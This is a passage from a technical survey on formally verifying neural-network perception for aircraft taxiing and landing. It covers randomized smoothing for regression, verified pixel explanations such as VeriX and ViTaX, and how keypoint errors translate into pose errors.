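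The competition also included SobolBox, which uses sampling to search for the highest and lowest outputs it can find and reports a property as proved if both are within the limits. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox matched the sound verifiers on all 60 taxiing problems, but the organisers penalised two of its 21 answers on the distance problems.

Two researchers had Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code write the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, over two months. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 main problems, against 3,164 for the winner, with no incorrect results. AI-written code has thus made strong verifiers much easier to build, though an error-free competition record is weaker evidence that a verifier is correct than a proof would be.

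### Noise, brightness, blur and movement

A proof for pixel noise assumes that every pixel can change independently. This is a fair model of sensor noise, but most changes on a runway affect many pixels together. Suppose a network estimates distance as a weighted sum of 128 pixels, where half the weights are +0.1 metres per unit of brightness and half are −0.1. If clouds part and every pixel becomes brighter by 0.05, the effects cancel and the estimate stays the same. If each pixel can change by 0.05 in whichever direction moves the estimate further from its original value, the estimate can move by 128 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.64 metres. A proof for pixel noise therefore covers uniform brightening of the same size, but a failed proof is weak evidence about how the network handles brightness.

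It is better to describe such a change by its own few parameters. Brightness and contrast need two:

new pixel = ψ · old pixel + φ

where ψ changes the contrast and φ the brightness. The verifier treats ψ and φ as the inputs and can split their ranges, as in the taxiing problems above. For blur, an engineer can use all mixtures of the sharp image and a blurred copy, which need only one parameter. Luo and Liu define their perturbation sets in this way, as all mixtures of an original image and several altered copies. However, a mixture of a sharp image and a strongly blurred one is not quite the same as a moderately blurred image, so the proof covers the mixtures and not every blur that a lens could produce.

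Movement is the hardest image change to represent as pixel noise. If a white line with brightness 0.9 shifts by one pixel across tarmac with brightness 0.1, the pixels at its edge change by 0.8. A pixel-noise set with ε = 0.8 would include the shifted image, but also almost any other image. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) makes the same point about small changes in camera angle.

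Two earlier methods, Semantify-NN and DeepG, handle shifts and rotations of the whole image. Semantify-NN adds the transformation to the network as extra layers and runs an ordinary verifier on the result, which often gives loose bounds. DeepG calculates two linear expressions for each pixel, in terms of the shift or rotation angle, and guarantees that the pixel's value lies between them. Estornell and colleagues instead bound each moving object separately and then combine the objects into one picture. They tested this on simple simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart.

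The movements that verifiers can handle as ranges of pixel values are tiny. One set of competition problems, MetaRoom, uses a classifier of indoor objects and moves the camera by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre or rotates it by angles such as 0.00025 degrees. The leading tools proved 93 of 100 properties. The set records only the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement, so it discards the connection between pixels. (A later section covers proofs for whole sets of camera positions.)

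Movement also changes what a regression model should output. A classifier should keep its label when a stop sign shifts sideways, but the estimated distance should change when the centreline shifts sideways because the aircraft has moved. Requiring the estimate to stay within δ of its original value would penalise a correct network. The limits have to move with the true position, like the sloping band in the taxiing problems.

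### Median smoothing for larger networks

Networks as large as Boeing's TaxiNet still often defeat methods that follow every neuron. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by treating the network as a black box. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and combines the outputs. For a classifier, the combined output is the most frequent label. Averaging might seem the obvious equivalent for estimates, but a few extreme values can distort an average. If 999 copies give 3 metres and one gives 1,003, the mean is 4 metres and the median is still 3. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, therefore proposed the median:

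g(x) = median of f(x + e)

where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel. They developed the method to limit how far an attacker can shift the boxes drawn by an object detector, and it requires no retraining.

The limits on g come from percentiles of the same noisy outputs. If an alteration has total size at most ε, then

percentile Φ(−ε/σ) of f(x + e) ≤ g(altered image) ≤ percentile Φ(ε/σ) of f(x + e)

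Here Φ(t) is the share of a bell curve that lies below t standard deviations. With ε = σ, the limits are about the 16th and 84th percentiles.

The case ε = σ shows why. The lower limit is then the 16th percentile of the estimates for noisy copies of the original image, so 16% of those estimates fall below it. The alteration shifts the centre of the noise by at most one standard deviation, which can raise a probability of 16% to at most 50%, since Φ(−1 + 1) = 0.5. So at most half of the estimates for noisy copies of the altered image fall below the limit, and their median cannot be below it. The same argument gives the upper limit.

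| ε/σ | Lower percentile | Upper percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 69 |
| 1 | 16 | 84 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 97.7 |

In the example with two ReLUs, with x = 0.5 and σ = ε = 0.5, the 16th percentile of the noisy input is about 0 and the 84th is about 1. Because f never decreases as x grows, the same percentiles of its output are f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 0.5. These are the limits, and they match the true range.

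For smoothing, ε limits the total size of the alteration, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so small changes to many pixels can add up to a large total. Changing all 216,000 brightness values in one of TaxiNet's images by 1/255, the smallest possible step, gives a total of √216,000 / 255, or about 1.8. To cover that with ε = σ, the noise would need a standard deviation of 1.8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, which would obscure the picture. With σ = 0.25, the guarantee covers one value changing by a quarter of the scale, but not every value changing by 1/255. It therefore suits alterations confined to a few pixels better than haze or a change in daylight.

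### Later versions for regression

Noise can make a network's estimates worse, especially if the network wasn't trained on noisy images. Denoised median smoothing adds a second network that removes noise from each noisy copy before the original network processes it. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024), which applies median smoothing to networks that score image quality, reports that denoising improved accuracy in object detection.

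Other methods turn the estimate into a yes-or-no question. For predicted pedestrian paths, *TrajRS* (2026) checks whether at least half of the noisy copies give a path within a safety distance of the true one. This limits the prediction's error, not only how much the prediction changes, but it requires the true path, so engineers can use it on recorded data but not during operation.

In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) criticise two similar methods, α-smoothing and RS-Reg. Both estimate how often the noisy outputs fall inside an acceptable region, but do not account for how far outside it the other outputs fall or how steeply the estimate changes. Both also guarantee that the smoothed estimate stays close to the original network's output, although the vehicle would use the smoothed estimate.

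Zhang and Frank return to the mean and deal with extreme values by measuring the variance C of the noisy outputs. If the smoothed estimate may change by at most δ, the alteration may have a total size of up to

R = σ √ln(1 + δ²/C)

They obtain a larger R by also measuring G, the steepness of the smoothed estimate at the original image. R is then the solution of

√(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R·G = δ

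Suppose σ = 0.25, the noisy estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres (so C = 0.25), and G is 0.2 metres per unit of brightness.

| Tolerance δ | R from the variance alone | R with the steepness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.050 | 0.115 |
| 0.6 m | 0.236 | 0.278 |

Knowing that the estimate is nearly flat around the image more than doubles R for the tight tolerance but increases it by less than a fifth for the loose one. The method can also use fixed limits on the output, such as the 10 metres in Boeing's code. Zhang and Frank's experiments used a network that estimates how far a handwritten digit is rotated, from images far simpler than those of a runway. In these experiments, using the steepness gave markedly larger values of R than α-smoothing did.

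### The price of smoothing

All these limits depend on percentiles, means or variances that nobody can calculate exactly for a large network. Engineers have to estimate them from samples, and the guarantee then holds only at a chosen confidence level. If they run the network on 1,000 noisy copies of an image with ε = σ, the 16th percentile would be roughly the 159th smallest estimate, but chance could have made that value too high. For 99.9% confidence, they have to use roughly the 120th smallest for the lower limit and the 120th largest for the upper one, which widens the range. The confidence level also applies to each image separately, so 99.9% confidence allows for about ten wrong limits on average over 10,000 images.

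*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for both prediction and certification the method's main weakness. The verifiers described earlier run before the vehicle moves, and the network then runs once per image. With smoothing, the vehicle must process many noisy copies of every image. If one run takes 10 milliseconds and the computer handles one copy at a time, 1,000 copies take 10 seconds, but the taxiing aircraft of Julian and colleagues needs a new estimate every second. Engineers can reduce the delay by using fewer copies, which makes the median less certain, or by running them in parallel, which requires more hardware.

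The guarantee covers only the smoothed model, so the vehicle cannot avoid the repeated runs by using the original network. *Position* (2025) makes the same distinction for classifiers. Suppose a network estimates 3 metres for nearly all versions of an image but 10 metres for one particular pattern of altered pixels. It still estimates 3 metres for almost all noisy copies of that altered image, so the median is 3 metres and the proof is correct. But an aircraft that ran the original network once on the altered image would steer using the 10-metre estimate.

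## Explanations that carry a proof

Researchers have combined heatmaps, which rank pixels without proving anything, with robustness proofs, which do not identify the pixels that matter. They use a verifier to decide which pixels belong in an explanation. The resulting verified explanation is a set of pixels with a proof that, as long as they keep their values, small changes to all the other pixels cannot move the output beyond the tolerance.

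Wu and colleagues built a tool called VeriX that computes such explanations for both classifiers and regression models. They divide the pixels of an image x into a set A, which stays fixed, and a set B, which may change. A is a verified explanation if

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every x′ that equals x on A and differs from x by at most ε at each pixel in B

The set of all pixels always meets the definition, because then nothing can change. A useful explanation is one that contains no unnecessary pixels.

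### Releasing one pixel at a time

VeriX begins with every pixel fixed and tries to release as many as it can:

1. Set each pixel to black (or invert its brightness) while leaving the others alone, and record how much the output changes. Sort the pixels from least to most sensitive.
2. Take the next pixel in this order. Use a verifier to check whether the output can change by more than δ when this pixel and all the pixels released so far vary by up to ε.
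3. If the verifier proves that it cannot, release the pixel. Otherwise, keep the pixel in the explanation. Return to step 2 until no pixels remain.

Suppose an image has only four pixels and the network is a simple weighted sum, in metres:

f(x) = 10x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ + 2x₄

With brightness values of 0.15, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.15, the estimate is 3.0 metres. Setting the pixels to black one at a time lowers it by 1.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 metres, so VeriX tries pixel 4 first and pixel 1 last. If ε = 0.05, the pixels can individually move the estimate by up to 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 metres. In this example, δ is 0.5 metres.

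| Pixels free to vary | Largest change in the estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 m | Release pixel 4 |
| 4, 3 | 0.3 m | Release pixel 3 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 0.5 m | Release pixel 2 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.0 m | Keep pixel 1 |

The explanation is pixel 1. As long as it stays at 0.15, the estimate stays between 2.5 and 3.5 metres for every permitted change to the other three pixels. The failed check also yields a counterfactual image, in which all four pixels are brighter by 0.05 and the estimate is 4.0 metres. With a complete verifier, VeriX produces one such image for every pixel it keeps.

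### Why the result may not be the smallest

No pixel in the final set is superfluous. VeriX keeps a pixel only if releasing it along with the pixels already released would let the output exceed the tolerance. Releasing more pixels later can only widen the range of possible outputs, so the kept pixel would still fail the check at the end. This argument requires a complete verifier, since an incomplete one may fail to prove that a pixel is safe to release.

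A different order can still give a smaller or larger set. If VeriX tried pixel 1 first, it would release that pixel, because a change of 0.5 metres is just within the tolerance. Also releasing pixel 2, 3 or 4 would then bring the total change to 0.7, 0.7 or 0.6 metres, so all three would have to stay. Pixels 2, 3 and 4 therefore also form a verified explanation with no superfluous pixel. This explanation is three times as large as the other one and shares no pixels with it.

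For a weighted sum, releasing the pixels in increasing order of weight always gives the smallest explanation. In a real network this order can fail because the pixels interact. The least sensitive pixel might have no effect by itself but move the estimate by more than δ when it changes together with any other pixel. VeriX would release that pixel first and then have to keep all the others, even if keeping that one pixel would have been enough. Guaranteeing the smallest explanation takes far too long on images, so VeriX uses the sensitivity order as a rule of thumb. It works fairly well. On handwritten digits, Wu and colleagues got explanations averaging 181 pixels with it and 294 with random orders. On traffic signs the difference was smaller, 357 against 384.

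The size of an explanation also depends heavily on ε and δ. The table shows what happens in the four-pixel example.

| ε | δ | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5 m | Empty |
| 0.05 | 0.5 m | Pixel 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 m | Pixels 1, 2 and 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 m | Pixels 1, 2 and 3 |
| 0.05 | 1.0 m | Empty |

An empty explanation means that the network is robust at that image, so no pixel has to stay fixed. For one handwritten zero, VeriX released every pixel at ε = 1%. A very large ε leaves almost every pixel in the explanation. A picture of a verified explanation is hard to interpret without both values.

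### VeriX on taxiing images

Wu and colleagues applied VeriX to a small network that estimates cross-track error from grey images of 27 × 54 pixels. The network has two hidden layers of 20 and 10 ReLUs and a mean error of 0.824 metres. They used ε = 5% and do not report the number of pixels in the explanations. They also do not report δ, so their pictures show which pixels VeriX kept but not how many metres the proofs allow the estimate to move.

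In the six examples that Wu and colleagues show, the explanations mostly follow the centreline and the outline of a more distant line. Some also include the bottom middle of the image, where there is no line. The researchers suggest that the network has to consider both where the centreline is present and whether it is absent from this area.

They also conclude that modest changes in brightness, such as those from different weather, will not compromise taxiing, but this doesn't follow from the proofs. The proofs assume that the pixels in the explanation stay fixed, and weather changes the brightness of the whole image. If the explanation isn't empty and the verifier settled every check, some image within 5% of the original moves the estimate by more than δ. That image may not look like a change in the weather, but the proofs don't rule out one that does.

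They measured running times on three other taxiing networks, with ε = 3%.

| Network | Average time per check | Average time per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 10 ReLUs | 0.020 s | 115 s |
| Two hidden layers of 30 ReLUs | 0.085 s | 387 s |
| Small convolutional network | 2.609 s | 8,815 s |

The last figure is almost two and a half hours for a single image. Regression does avoid one source of delay, since its checks don't have to compare a winning label with the others. Those comparisons made a network of the first type slower on handwritten digits, at 161 seconds per explanation, even though those images have only about half as many pixels.

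A faster, incomplete verifier preserves the guarantee but produces larger explanations, because any pixel it cannot prove safe to release stays in the explanation. On the digits, it cut the average time from 175 to 106 seconds and increased the average explanation size from 181 to 331 pixels.

To show what a proof adds, Wu and colleagues also tested Anchors, which selects parts of an image meant to be enough to determine the label but does not prove that they are. They kept those parts and replaced the rest with other images. For only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 traffic signs, the label stayed the same through all 1,000 replacements. Wu and colleagues list VeriX as 100% robust, but that figure refers to pixel changes of at most 5% for digits and 0.5% for signs. The comparison therefore does not show that VeriX's pixels would determine the label if the background were replaced.

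### Smaller explanations in less time

*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an improved tool, VeriX+. It ranks pixels by computing a lower bound on the output when each pixel alone varies by up to ε, and it first tries to release the pixels with the highest bounds. VeriX instead sets each pixel to black, which can be a much larger change than the proof covers.

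VeriX+ also checks pixels in batches. It tries to release half of them at once, and if the check fails, it splits the batch and tries each part. In the four-pixel example, the first check would release pixels 4 and 3 together. This gives the same explanation as checking one pixel at a time in the same order. It saves the most time when the explanation is small, because it can then release long runs of pixels together. In the worst case, when every pixel has to stay, it needs about 50% more checks than going one pixel at a time.

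Another procedure, adapted from the QuickXplain algorithm, changes the order as it runs. It sometimes finds slightly smaller explanations but usually takes longer than the batch search. The table shows results at ε = 1% for a taxiing network built as a transformer, a design that relates different parts of the image to each other.

| Ranking | Procedure | Pixels | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | One at a time | 150.2 | 749 s |
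| VeriX | Batches | 150.2 | 662 s |
| VeriX | QuickXplain | 150.2 | 687 s |
| VeriX+ | Batches | 91.2 | 378 s |
| VeriX+ | QuickXplain | 91.0 | 405 s |

The explanations became 39% smaller and took half as long to compute. Most of the time saved came from the new ranking, since batches alone saved only 12%. The 90% reduction in time that Wu and colleagues highlight comes from a digit classifier. All these averages exclude images with empty explanations. As with VeriX, the taxiing results don't include a value for δ, so an engineer can't tell whether 91 pixels are enough to keep the estimate within 10 centimetres or within 2 metres.

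### Explanation size as a warning sign

A large explanation may indicate that something is wrong with the output. Wu and colleagues found that a digit classifier's explanations averaged 177 pixels when its label was correct and 399 when it was wrong. They gave another digit classifier photographs of objects and traffic signs, cropped and converted to grey. A randomly chosen object photograph had a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit about 93% of the time. For traffic signs the figure was 98%. The classifier's confidence score separated the photographs from the digits less well in both cases.

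An earlier version of the work, *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024), made these two uses a main theme. The 2026 version presents them more cautiously, as illustrations rather than as competitors to the best detection methods.

The experiments used only classifiers, and the results may not carry over to estimates. A classifier's explanation tends to be large when the image is close to a decision boundary, where mistakes are also more common. An estimate has no such boundary, so the size of its explanation depends on how steeply the output changes near the image, compared with δ. A network that outputs 3 metres for every image has an empty explanation each time, however wrong it is. It is also far easier to tell traffic signs from digits than a wet runway from a dry one. A check that takes six minutes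 per image is too slow for an aircraft that needs a new estimate every second, though engineers could still use it to sort recorded images.

### Proving an "even if" statement

A verified explanation for a stop sign has to rule out every other label, although mistaking the sign for "60 km/h" is much more dangerous than mistaking it for "no passing". Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, let the user choose the alternative that matters. Their tool, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how strongly the score of the chosen alternative t responds to each one. It then looks for the longest run of pixels from the top of this ranking for which a verifier can prove

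lowest score of the original label > highest score of t

when those pixels vary by up to ε and all others stay fixed. The resulting statement has the form "even if these pixels change by up to ε, the stop sign will not become a 60 km/h sign". ViTaX finds the run by binary search, so an image of 1,458 pixels requires only about 11 checks.

VeriX holds the pixels in its explanation fixed, while ViTaX lets the pixels in its explanation vary. The definition has no direct equivalent for a model with one output, and Wang and colleagues do not write out a separate one for regression. They describe the explanation as depending on a targeted shift in the output. A natural way to express this, for a target ỹ above the current estimate, is

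highest estimate when only the pixels in A vary < ỹ

In the four-pixel example, with ε = 0.05 and a target of 3.6 metres, ViTaX would start with pixel 1, which can raise the estimate to 3.5 metres. Changing pixel 2 as well could raise it to 3.7, so the search would stop at pixel 1. ViTaX would then have proved that the estimate stays below 3.6 metres even if pixel 1 changes by up to 0.05. VeriX also selects pixel 1, but its proof requires pixel 1 to stay fixed while the others change.

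Wang and colleagues applied ViTaX to taxiing images of 27 × 54 pixels, using a network with a single hidden layer of 20 ReLUs. They call its output a steering angle. For small targeted shifts, the explanations lay mainly on the white lines near the centre of the image, and for larger shifts they included features further ahead. The paper covers the experiment in one paragraph and a set of example pictures, and doesn't report explanation sizes or running times. The experiment shows that ViTaX runs on a regression model but gives little basis for judging how well it works there.

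On classifiers, ViTaX took 12 seconds per digit, compared with 700 for VeriX. Its explanations were also smaller, with 121 pixels instead of 472, which Wang and colleagues count as an advantage. But the two sizes measure different things, and a larger ViTaX set is a stronger guarantee because more pixels can change together without producing the dangerous label. A weaker verifier also gives a smaller set. On the same network, an exact verifier proved the guarantee for 130 pixels on average and an approximate one for 111. For its largest networks, ViTaX used a solver from work on probabilistic robustness analysis, which gives a guarantee weaker than a proof.

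### When the verifier runs out of time

VeriX keeps a pixel both when the verifier finds an image that breaks the tolerance and when it runs out of time. In the first case the pixel is known to matter, and in the second nobody knows. For large networks almost every kept pixel can be of the unknown kind. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, define explanations relative to a particular verifier and its time limit, and sort the pixels into three groups:

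- Invariants are pixels that the verifier has proved safe to release.
- Counterfactuals are pixels for which it has found an image that changes the output.
- Unknowns are pixels for which it has given no answer.

The explanation consists of the counterfactuals and the unknowns. As with VeriX, the output provably does not change while these pixels stay fixed. When the search finds an unknown pixel, VeriX fixes it for all later checks, but the new definition by De Palma and colleagues lets it vary, which makes it easier to find images that change the output.

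If the verifier in the four-pixel example runs out of time on pixel 2, VeriX fixes pixel 2 and then checks pixel 1 while pixels 3 and 4 also vary. The largest possible change is then 0.8 metres. Under the new definition pixel 2 varies too, so the largest change is 1.0 metre and more images exceed the 0.5-metre tolerance. The explanation is pixels 1 and 2 in both cases, but under the new definition the user also learns that pixel 1 certainly matters and pixel 2 may not.

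The difference was large on a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs. Under the standard definition, explanations averaged 452 of the 784 pixels, and the verifier found no counterfactuals in four hours per image. Under the new definition, they averaged 457 pixels, of which 207 were counterfactuals, and took 74 minutes. These averages cover only three images, and an explanation that includes more than half of the image is still hard to interpret.

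The tool, FaVeX, also saves time by reusing work from one check to the next. If a search for a damaging image fails, FaVeX starts the next search from the image that came closest and varies only the newly added pixel. It also stops checking pixels in batches once it reaches one that it cannot release. On small networks, it computed standard explanations up to 16 times as fast as VeriX+'s batch search did with the same verifier.

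De Palma and colleagues define and test all of this only for classifiers. The three groups would also work for an estimate, because they only require a verifier that can return a proof, a counterexample or no answer. The ranking would need to change, because FaVeX sorts pixels by the gap between the winning score and the closest competing score. For an estimate, it could instead use the distance to the nearer of the two limits, f(x) − δ and f(x) + δ.

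### What the proof leaves open

Verified explanations are more trustworthy than heatmaps, as papers on them often say, in the sense that a sound verifier has checked a precise statement about infinitely many images. But that statement limits how much the network's estimate can change, not how wrong it can be, so adding a constant offset to every estimate would leave the verified explanations unchanged. Wu and colleagues note that VeriX explains an output whether or not it is correct.

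The proof also doesn't show that the network ignores the released pixels, although Wu and colleagues call them "irrelevant". Suppose a network subtracts 1 metre from its estimate whenever the brightness of one area is below 0.3, and the aircraft's shadow lowers it to 0.1. With ε = 0.05, the brightness can only vary between 0.05 and 0.15, so the network always subtracts the metre and VeriX can release the whole area. The estimate is still a metre lower than it would be without the shadow. An engineer who painted out the shadow and ran the network again would find this fault, but the verified explanation would not reveal it.

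A proof also does not make the chosen pixels meaningful. In the four-pixel example, pixel 1 alone is a verified explanation, and so is the set of pixels 2, 3 and 4. Both proofs are correct, so neither set can be *the* reason for the estimate. The verifier has not checked that the network has learned to find the centreline, though people readily conclude this when an explanation covers it. Each proof applies to only one image, whereas Prophecy's neuron patterns apply to many, even where no proof is possible.

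Wu and colleagues suggest, following a reviewer, that smaller size might be a rough sign that an explanation is more trustworthy, partly because smaller explanations look more sensible. A user can make any explanation smaller by lowering ε or raising δ, without changing the network, so sizes are comparable only when ε and δ are the same. In the later paper, they acknowledge that there is no consensus on size as a measure of quality and propose evaluations with people. Wang and colleagues also say that user studies with domain experts are needed to find out whether such explanations help anyone validate a model.

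## From errors in pixels to errors in position

The taxiing networks in the last section output metres, so a bound on their output is already a bound on the estimated position. A landing network like the one Valentin and colleagues built outputs the pixel coordinates of runway corners, and a geometric solver converts these into a pose. A verifier can bound how far the corners move in the image, but the effect of a two-pixel movement on the pose depends on which corners move, in which direction, and how far away the runway is.

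### How the solver finds the pose

To test a candidate pose, made up of a rotation R and a shift t, the solver first converts each keypoint's known real-world coordinates p into distances from the camera:

(X, Y, Z) = R·p + t

X is the distance to the right of the camera's line of sight, Y the distance below it and Z the distance ahead. The pinhole camera model, which Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, write out in full, then gives the position in the image:

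u = f · X / Z and v = f · Y / Z

Here u and v are in pixels from the image centre, and f is the focal length in pixels (in this section f never stands for the network). The solver looks for the R and t that minimise

Σₖ [ (uₖ − ûₖ)² + (vₖ − v̂ₖ)² ]

where ûₖ and v̂ₖ are the detected coordinates of keypoint k. If the network also outputs an uncertainty for each coordinate, the solver can divide each difference by it before squaring, so that doubtful corners count for less. Some misfit nearly always remains, and an onboard check can use it to reject bad detections.

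### What one pixel is worth

Suppose the focal length is 2,000 pixels and the runway begins 2,000 metres ahead. A point 1 metre further right then appears 2,000 × 1 / 2,000 = 1 pixel further right. If the network shifts the whole runway sideways by one pixel, the estimated position is off by 1 metre.

Distance is much harder to estimate. A runway of width W appears w = f·W / Z pixels wide, so the distance is Z = f·W / w. A 45-metre runway appears 45 pixels wide. If the network makes it 46 pixels wide, the estimated distance falls to 90,000 / 46, or about 1,957 metres. That one pixel has caused an error of about 44 metres. The error from a small change Δw is roughly

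ΔZ ≈ Z² / (f·W) · Δw

so it grows with the square of the distance, while the sideways error grows only in proportion to it.

| Distance to runway | Error from one pixel sideways | Runway width in the image | Error from one pixel of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 1 m | 45 pixels | 44 m |
| 1,000 m | 0.5 m | 90 pixels | 11 m |
| 500 m | 0.25 m | 180 pixels | 3 m |

The sideways figures assume that the camera's heading is known. If it isn't, the solver has to distinguish a sideways movement from a turn. A sideways movement of 1 metre and a turn of about 0.03 degrees both shift the near end of the runway by one pixel. On a runway 3 kilometres long, the far end is 5,000 metres away, so the sideways movement shifts it by only 0.4 pixels, while the turn shifts it by a full pixel. The solver has to separate the two using this difference of 0.6 pixels, which may be smaller than the network's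 own error.

Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculated how much this matters for a simulated runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long. They assumed random errors with a standard deviation of one pixel in each corner coordinate. Their camera has a longer focal length, about 7,350 pixels, so a one-pixel error in the runway's width at 2 kilometres changes the estimated distance by only 11 metres. They also computed bounds on the position error. The error should exceed these bounds undetected at most once in 100,000 cases, even if one corner may be grossly misplaced.

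| Direction | Solver estimates position and angles | Other instruments supply the angles |
|---|---|---|
| Along the runway | Over 700 m | Under 140 m |
| Sideways | 24 to 52 m | About 2.5 m |
| Height | 24 to 52 m | About 6 m |

Using more keypoints also tightens the bound. At a distance of 1 kilometre, the bound along the runway fell from over 400 metres with the four corners to under 26 metres with 30 points. If the pixel errors are independent, the part of the bound due to ordinary noise halves when the number of keypoints quadruples. Errors with a common cause, such as glare that shifts a whole edge, would not average out.

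Position estimates can be wrong even with the true keypoints, and no proof about the network could remove that error. On 1,000 runway images, *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* reports a median position error of about 201 metres with a network's keypoints and about 70 metres with the true ones.

### Turning a limit in metres into limits in pixels

Verifiers work on the network, so engineers have to convert a permitted pose error into permitted keypoint errors. The solver's answer has no simple formula, but for small errors it is nearly linear:

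change in pose ≈ M · e

Here e lists the errors in all the keypoint coordinates, and M is a table of sensitivities calculated at the original pose. If τ lists the permitted errors in the three position coordinates and three angles, the permitted keypoint errors are those that satisfy

−τ ≤ M · e ≤ τ

Take the runway at 2,000 metres again, with a known heading and only the two near corners. Let e_L and e_R be their sideways errors in pixels, and suppose the system tolerates 90 metres of error in distance and 4 metres sideways. The limits are

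44.4 · |e_R − e_L| ≤ 90 and |e_L + e_R| / 2 ≤ 4

In whole pixels, the gap between the corners may change by at most 2, and their average position by at most 4.

The first limit isn't quite safe. If the corners move 2 pixels closer together, the runway appears 43 pixels wide and the solver estimates 2,093 metres, an error of 93 metres rather than the 89 the linear formula gives. A verifier could correctly prove that the corners stay within these limits, and the distance error could still exceed the system's tolerance.

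Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, measured how often this happens. They used 23 keypoints on a parked airliner and tolerated errors of up to 10 degrees in each angle, 20 metres in distance from the camera and 4 metres in the other two directions. For each of 3,000 images, they ran the real solver on 5,000 random combinations in which every keypoint coordinate was at one end of its permitted range. About 0.1% of the combinations exceeded the pose tolerance. With the tolerance doubled, the share rose to 1.2%, because the linear formula is less accurate further from the original pose. With the tolerance halved, they found no violations.

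Shrinking the permitted keypoint errors can also provide a safety margin. Dividing them by 1.5 reduced the violations to about 7 in a million at the original tolerance. But 46 coordinates have 2⁴⁶ combinations of extremes, or about 70 trillion, so a sample of 5,000 per image can't establish that none of them fails. The step from pixels to metres is therefore supported only by testing, even when the step from image to pixels has a proof. *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2024), a related study of pose uncertainty, also found that a linear approximation was fast and often accurate but could be overconfident.

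### Verifying each keypoint separately

Many keypoint networks output a heatmap of pixel scores for each keypoint and take the highest-scoring pixel as the detected position. Treating each pixel as a label makes this a classification task, which existing verifiers can handle.

In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (2023), Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues did this for a Boeing landing network with about two million parameters. The network locates 16 keypoints at the runway's corners and on its threshold and touchdown markings. They required every keypoint to stay on the same pixel and gave their verifier up to three hours per question. The table shows the results for 20 images. The brightness values are presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 1, where the smallest step in an ordinary image file is about 0.004.

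| Image change | Size | Proved | Disproved | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the whole image | ±0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness of the whole image | ±0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness of the whole image | ±0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Independent noise on every pixel | 0.00000001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent noise on every pixel | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

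The proofs for pixel noise cover changes far too small to matter in practice. Kouvaros and colleagues could prove the property for more images when they restricted the noise to small areas around the keypoints. At a noise level of 0.01, they proved it for all the images with the smallest areas and for none with the largest.

Requiring the same pixel is too strict because a one-pixel shift in a single keypoint may hardly affect the pose. It is also too loose because the network works on images reduced from 4,000 × 3,096 to 112 × 112 pixels, so each of its pixels covers about 36 × 28 pixels of the original. A keypoint on the right pixel can still be many original pixels away from the true corner.

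Luo and colleagues dealt with the first problem by giving each keypoint its own permitted box, calculated from the pose tolerance. They replaced the last part of the network with a step that averages the scores in blocks, sized so that all permitted positions belong to one block. The verifier then has to prove that this block has the highest average score. The result applies to the original network only if each heatmap has a single, symmetrical peak. They checked this assumption statistically on thousands of images and found it mostly true.

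This method also scaled to a network with about 12 million parameters. With the pose tolerance raised by 50%, Luo and colleagues proved about 94% of the cases in which a small block of random pixels covered part of the image. The proofs took 5 minutes on average when the block was beside the aircraft and 26 minutes when it covered a keypoint.

Separate boxes are restrictive because they have to be safe for every combination of errors. In the two-corner example, the gap may change by at most 2 pixels. If each corner has its own limit, each can move by only 1 pixel, because the other might move 1 pixel the opposite way.

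| Left corner | Right corner | Error in the estimate | Joint limits | Separate boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels right | 3 pixels right | 3 m sideways | Permitted | Not permitted |
| 1 pixel left | 1 pixel right | 85 m too near | Permitted | Permitted |
| 2 pixels left | 2 pixels right | 163 m too near | Not permitted | Not permitted |

The separate boxes keep only 9 of the 43 whole-pixel combinations that satisfy the joint limits. The loss is far greater with more keypoints. When Luo and colleagues drew random poses within their tolerance, only about 3 in 100,000 produced keypoint errors that fit within all 23 boxes.

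### Verifying all keypoints together

Luo and Liu avoid the boxes by writing the joint limits directly into a mixed-integer program. The program searches for a failure. It starts from an over-approximation of the reachable set, which here contains every collection of heatmaps that the network could produce for the altered images. A solver then tries to satisfy all of these conditions at once:

1. The heatmaps belong to the over-approximation.
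2. Switches that are 0 or 1 select one pixel in each heatmap as the detected keypoint.
3. The errors of the selected pixels, taken together, break at least one of the joint limits.
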